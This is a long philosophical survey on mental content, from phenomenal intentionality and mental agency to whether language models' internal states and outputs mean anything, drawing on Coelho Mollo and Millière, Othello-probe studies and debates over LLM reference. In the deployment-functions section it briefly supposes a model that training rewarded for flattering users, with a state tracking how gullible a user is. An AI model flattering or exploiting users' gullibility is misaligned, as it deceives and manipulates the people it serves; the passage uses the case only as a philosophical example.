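The argument is most convincing for perception. It is hard to see how someone could have exactly your experience of the picture without it seeming to her that a picture was crooked. It is less obvious that experience determines what we think about when we aren't perceiving anything. Horgan and Tienson give the example of "Visiting relatives can be boring", which you can hear as a remark about going to see your relatives or about the relatives who come to see you. They say that the experience is different in each case, even though the words sound the same.

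Critics reply that the difference may lie in accompanying images, such as a long drive in one case and an aunt on the sofa in the other. Robert Wilson tried thinking twice that George Bush was President. The first time, he had in mind sights and sounds from a televised speech, and the second time he noticed nothing of the kind. A defender can say that different experiences can give a thought the same content, but then the experience must determine the content in some way that isn't apparent from the images. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that nobody has established the required link between differences in experience and differences in content, and they doubt that it exists outside perception.

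Horgan and Tienson also use experience to answer Quine. They say that thinking that rabbits have tails feels different from thinking about collections of undetached rabbit parts, so there is a fact about which of these you are thinking. Other defenders of this view say the same about plus and quus. Kripke objected that you could have any feeling you like while meaning quus. Defenders can answer that they mean the experience of thinking that very thing, not a feeling that accompanies the thought. This avoids Kripke's objection but makes their view resemble the view that meaning is primitive, which he called mysterious.

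One advantage of the view is that it can explain thoughts about things that don't exist. A character in Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Intentionality a Relation?* points out that thinking that Santa Claus is jolly differs from thinking that Pegasus is jolly. If thoughts were relations to ordinary objects, neither thought would have anything to be related to. Kriegel concludes that representing something doesn't require a relation to it. Thinking of Bigfoot is having a certain kind of experience, which you can have whether or not Bigfoot exists.

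### Twins and sleepers

An externalist will reply that when you think about Bill Clinton, your duplicate on Twin Earth is thinking about someone else, and a brain that had always been in a vat would not be thinking about anyone. Horgan and Tienson agree. In their example, Alfred and Bertrand look at two different barns and each says "That's an old barn". Each statement's truth depends on the age of the barn its speaker is looking at. But the two statements also share a condition, that there must be an old barn in front of the speaker. Horgan and Tienson think that experience fixes only this shared condition, which they call narrow. They still consider this the more fundamental kind of content, because it determines what something would have to be like for you to be thinking about it.

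Here they face a version of Kripke's argument about Gödel. If your thought is about whoever fits what you take for granted about Gödel, it may turn out to be about Schmidt. They could say instead that it is about the person whom people around you call "Gödel". Your experience then contributes something like an intention to defer to those people, and their use of the name determines whom you are thinking about.

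An externalist could also deny that experience depends only on the brain. Dretske came to think that what an experience is like is determined by what the senses have the function of indicating. The fact that the world affects us only through nerve signals doesn't refute this, since physically identical things can still differ, as a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery do. But Dretske's view implies that Swampman could break his leg and feel no pain, which is even harder to believe than that he has no thoughts.

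Unconscious thoughts are a more awkward problem for phenomenal intentionality. You believed five minutes ago that monkeys like bananas, although you probably weren't having any experience connected with monkeys. Strawson, in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, accepts that someone who knows you is in a sense aware of your existence while she is dreamlessly asleep, but denies that she is then in any state with mental content. He thinks she is only disposed to have conscious thoughts about you, and admits that much of this is a question of terminology. Mendelovici also denies that such standing beliefs are really intentional. Bourget thinks they get their content from conscious thoughts, and that we may have some experiences we are unaware of. On Kriegel's account, an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would ascribe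 to it.

Christopher Peacocke's objection to dispositional accounts concerns people whose conscious thoughts don't match their behaviour. A manager might sincerely tell himself that women are as capable as men but always give the difficult work to men. We would naturally say that he unconsciously believes women are less capable, although he is disposed to think the opposite whenever he considers the question. His behaviour seems to matter more here than any experience he has or would have. Kriegel's interpreter could take that behaviour into account, but then experience alone no longer fixes the content of the manager's belief.

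The case for phenomenal intentionality is therefore good for perception, disputed for conscious thought and poor for unconscious belief. Even where the theory works, the individual doesn't choose the content, which is also true on the other accounts of perception. Similarly, the man in the Chinese room understands the English word "hamburger" without having to do anything to make it mean hamburgers.

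### How much of thinking is something we do?

Helen believes that the tree in her garden is an elm, because the previous owner told her so. A visitor says it looks more like a beech. She thinks about this and then goes out to examine the leaves. Elm leaves have toothed edges, but these are smooth and wavy, so she concludes that the tree is a beech.

Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, would say that Helen did very little of this thinking. She could set her mind to the question and keep her attention on it, but after that "the rest is waiting" (quoted in Seli 2017, *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*). The process is ballistic in that it runs largely without her once she has started it. The conclusion that the tree is a beech comes to her, and she doesn't produce it as she might raise her arm.

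A simple argument supports part of Strawson's claim. To choose to think that the tree is a beech, Helen would already have to have that thought in mind. So when a thought first occurs to her, she can't have chosen that very thought. But Strawson's claim also covers deliberate reasoning, where it is less secure. Seli takes him to require that we control an action directly, without bringing it about by doing something else. This is too strict, because turning on a light is surely an action, even though people do it by pressing a switch. Seli argues that even the mental efforts Strawson counts as actions would fail this requirement.

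Strawson also reports that thoughts don't feel like things he does. Seli suspects that Strawson's theory may have influenced this feeling. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people moved a cursor around a screen together, and one of them secretly forced some of the stops. The other person rated these stops as more intended if she had heard the name of the object the cursor stopped on through headphones shortly beforehand. In another study, people who had read essays against free will showed less of the usual tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. Both experiments involved bodily movements, so they provide little evidence about reasoning. If beliefs can weaken a feeling of control, they can presumably strengthen one too, so reports from people who feel that they direct their thoughts are no more reliable than Strawson's.

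This dispute concerns how thoughts arise, and we could settle it without learning what they are about. Helen's conclusion would be about beeches whether she reached it deliberately or it came to her spontaneously.

### Managing a belief and making up your mind

Still, Helen's belief doesn't seem to merely happen to her, as hiccups do, because we can ask her why she thinks the tree is a beech and expect an answer. Pamela Hieronymi explains how this is possible even though we can't believe things at will. According to PhilPapers' summary, her 2006 position is that forming beliefs and intentions is less than voluntary, and so unlike bodily action.

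Suppose a friend offers Helen £1,000 to go on believing that the tree is an elm. She can't earn the money by deciding to believe it, but she could *manage* her belief, much as she might manage the temperature of a room. For example, she could visit a hypnotist, or have the tree felled and plant an elm in its place. The money gives her a reason to do these things, but it has no bearing on whether the tree she has now is an elm.

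Hieronymi contrasts this with the control we exercise over an attitude when we answer a question. To believe that the tree is a beech is to have settled, for yourself, whether it is one. Helen changes her belief by changing her answer because of the leaves. She can't give whatever answer she likes, but it is up to her to defend the belief because it is her answer.

The same applies to intentions. In a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to get the money, which arrives tomorrow morning. Many people think you couldn't form the intention, since you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. If they are right, our intentions aren't wholly subject to our will, so they are unlikely to be how we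 control the content of our other mental states.

Richard Moran uses a similar idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) to explain why we have a special authority over our own beliefs. If you ask Helen whether she believes that the tree is a beech, she can answer by thinking about the tree, not herself, and deciding whether it is a beech. By contrast, someone might learn from her therapist that she feels a dead parent abandoned her. She may accept this on good evidence but see no reason to think that the parent did abandon her. She then knows about her attitude only as another person might. The manager is in a similar position if a colleague shows him a list of the people he has given difficult work to. On reflection he judges that women are just as capable, but that judgment hasn't been enough to change how he behaves.

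In "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996), Burge connects this authority with the ability to criticise one's own reasoning. Suppose Helen remembers that the previous owner also called the holly a laurel. Seeing that she had poor grounds for her belief about the elm immediately gives her a reason to reconsider it. If her husband held the belief on the same grounds, she would have to persuade him to reconsider it. Burge argues that nobody could reason critically if they knew their own beliefs only in the way they know other people's. As in his reply about slow switching, this authority doesn't include control over what the belief is about.

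Helen has control over how she reasons about the tree, but not over which trees count as elms. She could pursue the question or finish her breakfast. She had to judge whether to accept the visitor's opinion and how much weight to give the leaves. She can also decide whether to commit herself by telling the visitor that he was right, or to wait until a botanist has seen the tree.

She could revise her belief only because what "elm" applied to wasn't up to her. If the word applied to whatever she was prepared to call an elm, the leaves couldn't have shown that she was wrong. She could stop deferring to other people and use "elm" for any large tree in her garden. Her sentence "That's an elm" would then be true, but she would mean something different by it, and her earlier belief about the tree would still be false.

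### Haugeland on getting things right

John Haugeland thought that you can't have genuine thoughts about things unless you can hold yourself to a standard in this way. He denied that his birds could mistake striped butterflies for yellow ones, because nothing they do amounts to treating their reaction as a mistake. In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), he uses chess to explain what they lack. Suppose you seem to see a rook move diagonally. If you are really playing chess, you can't just accept this. You have to check whether it was a bishop, whether you misread the board or whether your opponent is cheating. If such things kept happening and you couldn't explain them, you would eventually have to give up the game.

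Haugeland thinks science and everyday perception are similar. In both, we have a view about what is possible for things of a certain kind, and we are prepared to find out what has gone wrong when something seems to violate it. For example, if Helen finds toothed leaves and smooth ones on the same branch, she should look again, and perhaps consider whether somebody has grafted one tree onto another, rather than conclude that the tree is both an elm and a beech. This requires a commitment, by which Haugeland means a determination to keep going with a practice and to take its failures seriously, rather than a promise to other people. Each person has to have this determination for herself, and in this respect Haugeland gives the individual a larger role than Brandom does.

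The condition seems too strict for content in general. A two-year-old who points at a dog and wants to stroke it is surely thinking about the dog, although she has no settled view about what is possible for dogs. Haugeland accepts that animals and small children have only a lesser kind of intentionality, but on teleosemantic theories their states can already be correct or incorrect. His account also risks the same circularity as Brandom's, since you apparently need to be able to think about rooks to insist that a rook can't move diagonally.

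Even if commitment is necessary for thought, it doesn't determine what a thought is about. Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth could be equally committed to getting things right about what they call "water". Each would check surprising results and give up his beliefs when the evidence required it. But Oscar would still be thinking about H2O and his counterpart about XYZ.

These views conflict with different versions of the claim that content is free-floating. Horgan, Tienson and Searle, who holds that brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, deny that all content is world-dependent. They can accept that content is unchosen and that no intention fixes it, but they must reject ownerless content, because an experience is always somebody's. Hieronymi, Moran and Burge must reject it too, because a belief is always somebody's answer to a question, but they can accept everything else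 the externalist says about what the question means. Only Haugeland challenges the strict claim that content can be intention-free, and only if a determination to get things right counts as an intention. On his view, such a determination would help to make Helen's thought a thought, but the trees and the people who named them would still make it about elms.

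## Whether training gives a machine's internal states content

Neural networks differ from both the frog, whose visual signals nobody planned, and the coin detector, whose states were each given a meaning by an engineer. People build neural networks on purpose but don't design most of what happens inside them. A network contains a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a language model, the input is text, and the output is a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Given "The capital of Australia is", an untrained model produces probabilities little better than random. A training program compares them with the word that actually came next and changes the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of words. Engineers choose the text, the layout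 of the network and the rule for changing the parameters. Training then produces the final parameter values, and therefore the network's patterns of activity, without any engineer deciding that a certain pattern will stand for Canberra.

In older AI programs, programmers decided what the symbols stood for. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he developed at MIT in 1968, moved simulated blocks around in response to typed commands, and its code specified which simulated objects "red" and "block" applied to. Nobody has this authority over the internal states of a language model, so if those states have content, something other than a programmer's decision must fix it.

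### The grounding problem

Suppose you know no language and have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Looking up one string of shapes only leads you to more shapes, never to anything they stand for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example to explain the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer could mean something independently of the people who interpret them. He drew on Searle's Chinese room, but he was asking about meaning rather than understanding, and he thought the problem could be solved.

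Language models compute with vectors, long lists of numbers. In training, words that occur in similar contexts come to have similar vectors, so the vector for "dog" isn't arbitrary in the way that the sound of the word is. But if a model learns only from text, its vectors seem to reflect only how words go together, and it isn't obvious how any of them could be about dogs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the vectors of some language models can nevertheless be about things in the world.

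Coelho Mollo and Millière begin by separating several things that researchers call grounding. A system might link the word "dog" to images of dogs, to other words such as "pet" and "furry", or to a database of facts about dogs. Two speakers can also establish common ground by checking that they use "dog" in the same way. Each of these connects one representation to another, which leaves open what connects the second one to the world. Harnad's own solution, linking symbols to sensory representations, has the same defect. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that solving the problem requires referential grounding, a connection between the representation and actual dogs. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind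 but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

### Training in the role of selection

Etiological accounts extend teleosemantics to machines by treating training as a kind of selection or learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that for a state to be about something in the world, it must carry information about that thing, and selection must have preserved the state because it carried that information. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also appeal to functions acquired through selection or learning, along with several other theories of representation whose main conditions they think language models satisfy.

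The information condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about dogs and rainstorms partly because they have come across them, so their text carries information about dogs and rainstorms. Even the order of words can reflect the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". A model gets all of this information second-hand, as people often do. Most people know of enriched uranium only through what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A language model would be one more link in this chain of communication. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that depending *completely* on such chains makes language models substantially different from animals.

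It is harder to show that training preserves states *because* they carry information about the world. Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, which looks like a purely linguistic task. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns what developers do afterwards. To turn a text predictor into a chatbot, they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then adjust the parameters to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Suppose the judges go by factual accuracy alone, and the model sometimes names Sydney as the capital of Australia and sometimes Canberra. The argument is as follows:

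1. The judges prefer "Canberra" because it is true.
2. Training strengthens whatever internal states made that answer more likely.
3. So it preserves those states because they help the model give answers that fit the facts about Australia.
4. So the states have the function of carrying information about Australia, and they misrepresent it when they lead to "Sydney".

The first step is open to an objection, because judges can only reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that the capital was Sydney, training would favour "Sydney", and the states it preserved would have done exactly what they were selected for. A frog that snapped at pellets went hungry however much they looked like flies, because its success depended on getting food. Here success depends on the judges' opinions, so the states may have the function of tracking what judges will accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière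 could reply that when judges check their facts carefully, approval is a means of selecting for truth. Their argument is stronger for training in which opinion plays a smaller part. If a model writes a computer program and the reward depends on whether the program runs, a judge's false belief can't make a program that crashes succeed.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this further training is a "relatively marginal procedure". Models are already impressive before it, he argues, so it would be odd if this training gave them intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple organisms have states with content. This seems right, and a short process can establish a function. The Pepsi-Cola franchise holder in Panama, for example, could give a machine a new function in an afternoon. But their reply applies only to states that the further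 training acted on, and only for subjects in which that training rewarded accuracy.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that learning to predict text can be enough by itself to give a model's internal states content. People can report that a train was late in thousands of ways. A model could memorise which words tend to follow each wording, or it could have a single state that tracks whether the train was late and use that state to predict what follows any of the wordings. The single state needs far fewer parameters, so training should tend to favour it. On this view, the state's immediate function is to predict the next word, and its ultimate function is to track whether the train was late.

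They are right to put this forward more tentatively, because training on text rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not it was true. A novel about a late train serves this purpose as well as a railway company's records. Patrick Butlin also bases content on the tasks that shape a system, but he reaches a different conclusion in "Sharing Our Concepts with Machines" (2023). He argues that pure language models cannot represent the objects that the text describes, because they perform only linguistic tasks. Chatbots are better candidates, because they may perform tasks that concern the world outside language.

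### Cameras, robots and ovens

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that whether a system's internal states are about the world depends on its history of learning, so adding a camera doesn't settle the matter. Their example is CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Its training rewards only correct matches, so they doubt that its states acquire the function of tracking anything beyond the pictures and captions. Similarly, if engineers attach an already trained language model to a robot to turn spoken commands into movements, the model's states don't become about the room just because the robot moves through it.

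Training that depends on the results of a robot's actions is different. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the models of the company Physical Intelligence, whose training combines images, language, the robot's body position and records of its movements. At least some states in these systems persist because they help choose actions that have the right effect. A child learns to reach for a cup in a similar way.

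Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the post, asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a PID controller, a simple device that can hold an oven at a set temperature. An engineer adjusts the controller until it works, so it too has its states because they guide successful behaviour. An etiological theorist could accept that the controller represents the temperature, as some teleosemanticists accept that bacteria represent things. Content in machines would then be much older and less remarkable than the debate about language models implies. Or she could follow Schulte and require a system to track a constant feature through changing stimulation. Language models might still qualify, since many different sentences can describe one late train, but the controller probably wouldn't.

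### Altering a state to see what it does

These arguments predict that a network will have internal states that track the world and help to produce its output. Researchers often look for such states with a probe, a small program trained to read some fact from a network's activity. For example, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could estimate the location of a city or landmark from a language model's activity as it processed the name.

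A successful probe shows correlation, which isn't enough for representation. The network may not use the information, just as a tree doesn't use the number of its rings. The probe itself might also do most of the computation needed to extract the information. Correlation is also symmetric. *Teleosemantics!*, an informal essay on the subject, points out that a map carries exactly as much information about the territory as the territory carries about the map, so something else must explain why the map is about the territory and not the other way round. The essay's explanation is that someone adjusted the map to fit the territory.

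The best-known experiments that go beyond correlation use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. To know which moves are legal, you therefore need to know the current colour of each disc, which can change many times. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without ever giving it the rules or showing it a board. The move it rated most probable was illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions.

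Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, against roughly 26% for similar probes on an untrained network. They then altered the model's activity so that the probe would report a different colour for one disc, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the model can't have been repeating games from its training.

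Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the model used a simpler code than this suggested. Its states recorded whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white. When the researchers flipped a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activity, its predictions changed accordingly. The rules for legal moves are the same for both colours, although black and white seem the obvious categories to someone looking at a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if large models have content at all, some of it may similarly not match human concepts, or even be wholly alien to us.

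Coelho Mollo and Millière count the Othello model among the best evidence that predicting sequences can give states a function that involves more than text. But Li and colleagues generated most of their games by computer, and those games had no physical boards for the model's states to be about. A position in Othello also follows from the list of moves by fixed rules, whereas the weather doesn't follow from what people write about it, so a sceptic could describe the position as a complicated property of the list. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier, and think that prediction alone produces states about the world only in limited domains.

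Researchers have since altered the internal states of general-purpose models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It answered "Austin". They found that before it answered, the model showed activity that also appeared in other contexts about Texas. When they replaced this with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, and the model wasn't simply producing a word that often appears near "Dallas".

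This is good evidence that the model uses the state, but it doesn't settle whether the state is about Texas or about the word "Texas". The linguistic interpretation is more natural in another case from the same study. When the model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", activity linked to "rabbit" appeared before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the second line ended in "habit" instead. The model was apparently preparing a rhyme, which depends on the sound of the word rather than on the animal. Changing the state changed the output in both experiments, so a successful intervention isn't enough to show whether a state is about a thing or a word.

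### The same network without its history

An etiological theorist would settle this by asking why training preserved the state, but no experiment on the finished model can reveal that directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a version of Davidson's Swampman. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random parameters, and by coincidence they match those of a trained model. This "swamp LLM" would answer every question as the trained model does, and the researchers who replaced Texas with California would get the same result. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its internal states would still be about nothing, because no history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even a little further training would begin to give those states functions.

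In another example, a model learns only to predict text but happens to end up with the same parameters as one that was also trained on people's preferences. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first model would have only whatever content predicting text can establish. Two identical models could then differ in what their states are about.

This makes it more pressing to ask, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) does, whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account they could, since the swamp LLM is. Coelho Mollo and Millière can still say that content explains something, because a trained model has its Texas state as a result of what that state did in training, while the swamp LLM has the same state by luck. But someone who wants to know why a model fails today, and how to repair it, may not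 care how the state got there.

### Functions that come from use

The main alternative for such a person is to look at what people use the model for. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes that the states of AI systems get their content from deployment functions. The proposal has two parts:

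- A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A part of the system has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's doing G by doing F.

If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if its training rewarded only predicting text. If one of its states helps it answer by carrying information about Texas, carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so.

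An obvious objection is that nobody at the company knows about this state. The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque neural networks can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. An engineer who puts a spring in a watch has an idea of what the spring will do, but one who trains a network has no such idea about any particular pattern of activity.

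*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends the deployment account with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. On this account, forming the plates was a function of the minerals, because the builders' purpose for the whole extends to its parts, whether or not anyone knows about them.

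This is a persuasive answer to Hurshman, but a poor argument against etiological functions. Roman builders presumably kept using recipes that had worked, so the minerals also have a history of effects that helped to preserve the recipe. To separate the two accounts, we need a builder who accidentally mixes the first batch of the right concrete and uses it for a harbour wall. If the minerals already have the function of forming plates, that function must come from her purpose. Some people will think they do have it, while others will say that she was lucky and that the plates are useful to her without being *for* anything. The example doesn't give Hurshman a reason to abandon the second view.

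Deployment functions have some advantages over a weaker notion that philosophers call a role function. A part's role function is whatever it contributes to something the whole system can do, so a part that stops making its contribution just plays a different role. But if people deploy the system to answer questions, it is supposed to answer them, and a part that gets in the way is malfunctioning.

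Etiological functions have this advantage too, so the case for preferring deployment functions rests mainly on what interpretability researchers want to explain. These researchers study the insides of networks to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that they therefore care about how parts contribute to present tasks, and hardly at all about history.

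This describes some of their work well, but harmful behaviour is a problem for the argument. Suppose training accidentally rewarded a model for flattering its users, and one of its states tracks how easily a user is taken in. Nobody deployed the model to flatter anyone, and the state doesn't help it answer questions correctly. On the deployment account, the state doesn't have the function of tracking gullibility, so the account gives us no reason to say that it represents gullibility. But a researcher would want to say that it does, to explain the flattery. The etiological account allows her to say so, because training preserved the state for tracking gullibility.

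### One state under both accounts

Suppose most of the text in a model's training data repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model has learned only to predict text. One of its states, W, becomes active when a sentence makes a claim that writers generally treat as true, and makes the text that follows more likely to agree with that claim. A company then deploys the model to answer factual questions. When someone asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, W becomes active and the model answers that it is.

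The answer is false, but the two accounts differ on whether W is in error. On the etiological account, training preserved W because it helped to predict what people write. People do write that you can see the wall from the Moon, so W has performed its function. It correctly represents the claim as one that writers accept, and the mistake is using this model to find out about the Moon. A defender of the argument from text prediction might say that W's ultimate function is to track the truth, since most of what people write in earnest is true. But whenever common opinion differed from the truth, training favored states that predicted the opinion.

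On the deployment account, W contributes to the company's purpose by carrying information about which claims are true. This claim is false, so W has misrepresented it. If the company sold the model to a folklorist studying what people believe, W would immediately represent the same claim correctly, although nothing inside the model had changed. Dennett made the same point about a coin detector moved to Panama.

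However, a coin detector usually has one owner with one purpose, while thousands of people can use the same language model at once. One of them may want facts about the Great Wall while another wants a convincing myth for a novel. Defenders of the deployment account could say that W has a different content in each conversation, or that the company's purpose overrides those of its customers. Content that varies with use is no stranger than a stone being a good doorstop and a bad paperweight. But it means that we can't find out what W represents just by studying the model and its past, and that there may be no single answer.

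If the company then trained the model on carefully checked answers, the two accounts could agree. Training would weaken W's influence wherever common opinion was wrong and preserve states that helped the model answer correctly. Etiological and deployment functions would both favour the truth about the Great Wall. The disagreement matters most when people use a model for something its training didn't reward.

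On the deployment account, W's content is derived, since W is about the truth of claims only because people want true answers. On the etiological account, W's content still depends on people, since engineers set up the training and other people wrote the text, but W doesn't represent what it does because any of them meant it to. Similarly, sheepdogs exist because farmers wanted dogs to herd sheep, but a farmer can't turn a dog's perception of a sheep into a perception of a goat by deciding to keep goats. If W gets its content from training, the company can't change that content by changing its plans for the model.

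## Whether a language model's words mean anything

If asked for the capital of Spain, Anthropic's chatbot Claude will answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". If an ant crawling across a beach happened to trace those letters in the sand, its trail would not be about Madrid, although we could easily read it as an English sentence. Is the chatbot's sentence meaningless like the ant's trail, or meaningful like the same sentence in a text from a friend? Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, separate this question from whether Claude itself means anything by the sentence. The two questions are closely connected if words need an intention behind them to have meaning. Otherwise, the sentence could be true even if nobody means it.

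### An argument that the words are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think chatbots are like the ant. They argue as follows:

1. A use of words has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have these intentions.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

Their main example for the first premise is a woman called Sita, who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take her to mean the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had good reason to understand it differently.

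Sita babysits Malik, who is five years old and 130 cm tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if she is comparing him with other boys his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her intention determines which comparison she is making. If a chatbot produced the sentence without any such intention, it would not have said anything in particular about Malik.

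Even a word that is neither ambiguous like "bat" nor context-dependent like "tall" could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to connect a use of it with one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that the speaker's intention determines which kind of English she is speaking. But they don't think she can make a word mean whatever she likes. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she knows that nobody there will understand her.

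People rarely think about conventions when they talk, and small children can't, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only *implicit* intentions. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the piece of sports equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to talk about the animal, even if she couldn't describe that intention. Requiring only implicit intentions makes the first premise easier to accept but the second harder to defend, because a machine could plausibly have an internal state that leads it to produce a word.

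If the argument is sound, we need to explain how people learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that we pretend a competent speaker wrote the words, and so give them an "ersatz" meaning. Suppose you ask whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers, "A bat can." Taking "bat" to mean the animal is more useful than taking it to mean a baseball bat, but on their view it isn't more correct.

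### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply to people who doubt that a system trained only on text could refer to anything. In their example, Luke first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he texts you the claim. Gödel proved it, so Luke's claim is false, but it is still about Peano. As in Kripke's examples, the name refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same article could produce the same sentence. The words it trained on had the same history, even if the model has no access to that history.

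Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text, but he learns to send messages, such as "Get me out of here!" They think Izzy could refer to Peano too. The example is good evidence that someone can refer to things they have never perceived. But Izzy wants to get out, so the example doesn't show that a system with no wants or intentions could refer to anything.

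Kripke held that you borrow a name only if you intend to use it as the person you learned it from did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use this to answer the Peano example. They think the person who reads the article forms a concept of Peano, which leads her to use his name, and that a language model can't do this. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that borrowing may require some implicit intention. They leave open whether models have one, but warn against requiring more of models than of children.

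Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model's design can do the job that an intention does in people. When you first learn a name, your intention to use it as other people do ensures that you will carry on using it that way. A language model's design ensures this instead, because engineers build the model to use words as its training texts use them. Once you know a name, you use it more or less automatically, and Koch thinks it goes on referring to the same person as long as you don't intend to use it differently. A system without intentions easily meets this condition. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy "needlessly controversial" and prefers an account inspired by J. L. Austin, who studied the things people do with words, such as promising and warning. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*,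 defends the Kripkean account.

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses texts only as evidence of which words tend to follow which. He compares this to using books by Kant and A. J. Ayer to find out how often "and" occurs in philosophy, where it wouldn't matter what either of them meant. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, although he accepts that it can't inspect its own workings. The description is right in outline, but the comparison isn't a good one. Training, unlike counting, produces a system that goes on using "and" where English speakers would, and Koch's argument requires only this continuity of use.

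Koch's account has more difficulty with names that have more than one bearer. He thinks the design of language models rules out cases like Kripke's, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to an aardvark. But suppose a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks how often to bathe him. If the chatbot's answer refers to anyone, it should be the aardvark. Koch accepts that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user, so one chain of communication leads from its word "Napoleon" to the emperor and another to the aardvark, and something has to determine which chain a particular answer continues.

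Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever face the same problem. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that philosophers have tied their theories of meaning too closely to human psychology and should look for more general versions. They suggest that a system can refer to the dominant source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if most of the information came from a famous boxer, a chatbot that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer.

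### What designers want and what words are for

Wheeler thinks a chatbot's words can have meaning. He and his son are both called Samuel, and their bank sends each of them automatic emails headed "Message for SAMUEL". In each email the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. Wheeler says the general intentions of the bank's programmers and staff are enough to fix whom the name refers to. Similarly, a chatbot's sentences can be true, as a thermostat's display can, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

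Stone and Stojnić explain why this works better for older systems. Someone who programs the signs in a railway station decides which words appear when a train is late. The bank's program likewise has a rule that inserts the customer's name. But no designer decided what a chatbot should refer to when it writes "those pieces". The general aim of giving true answers doesn't settle what the words refer to either, because you have to know what an answer means before you can tell whether it is true. If an answer meant whatever would make it true, the chatbot could hardly ever be wrong.

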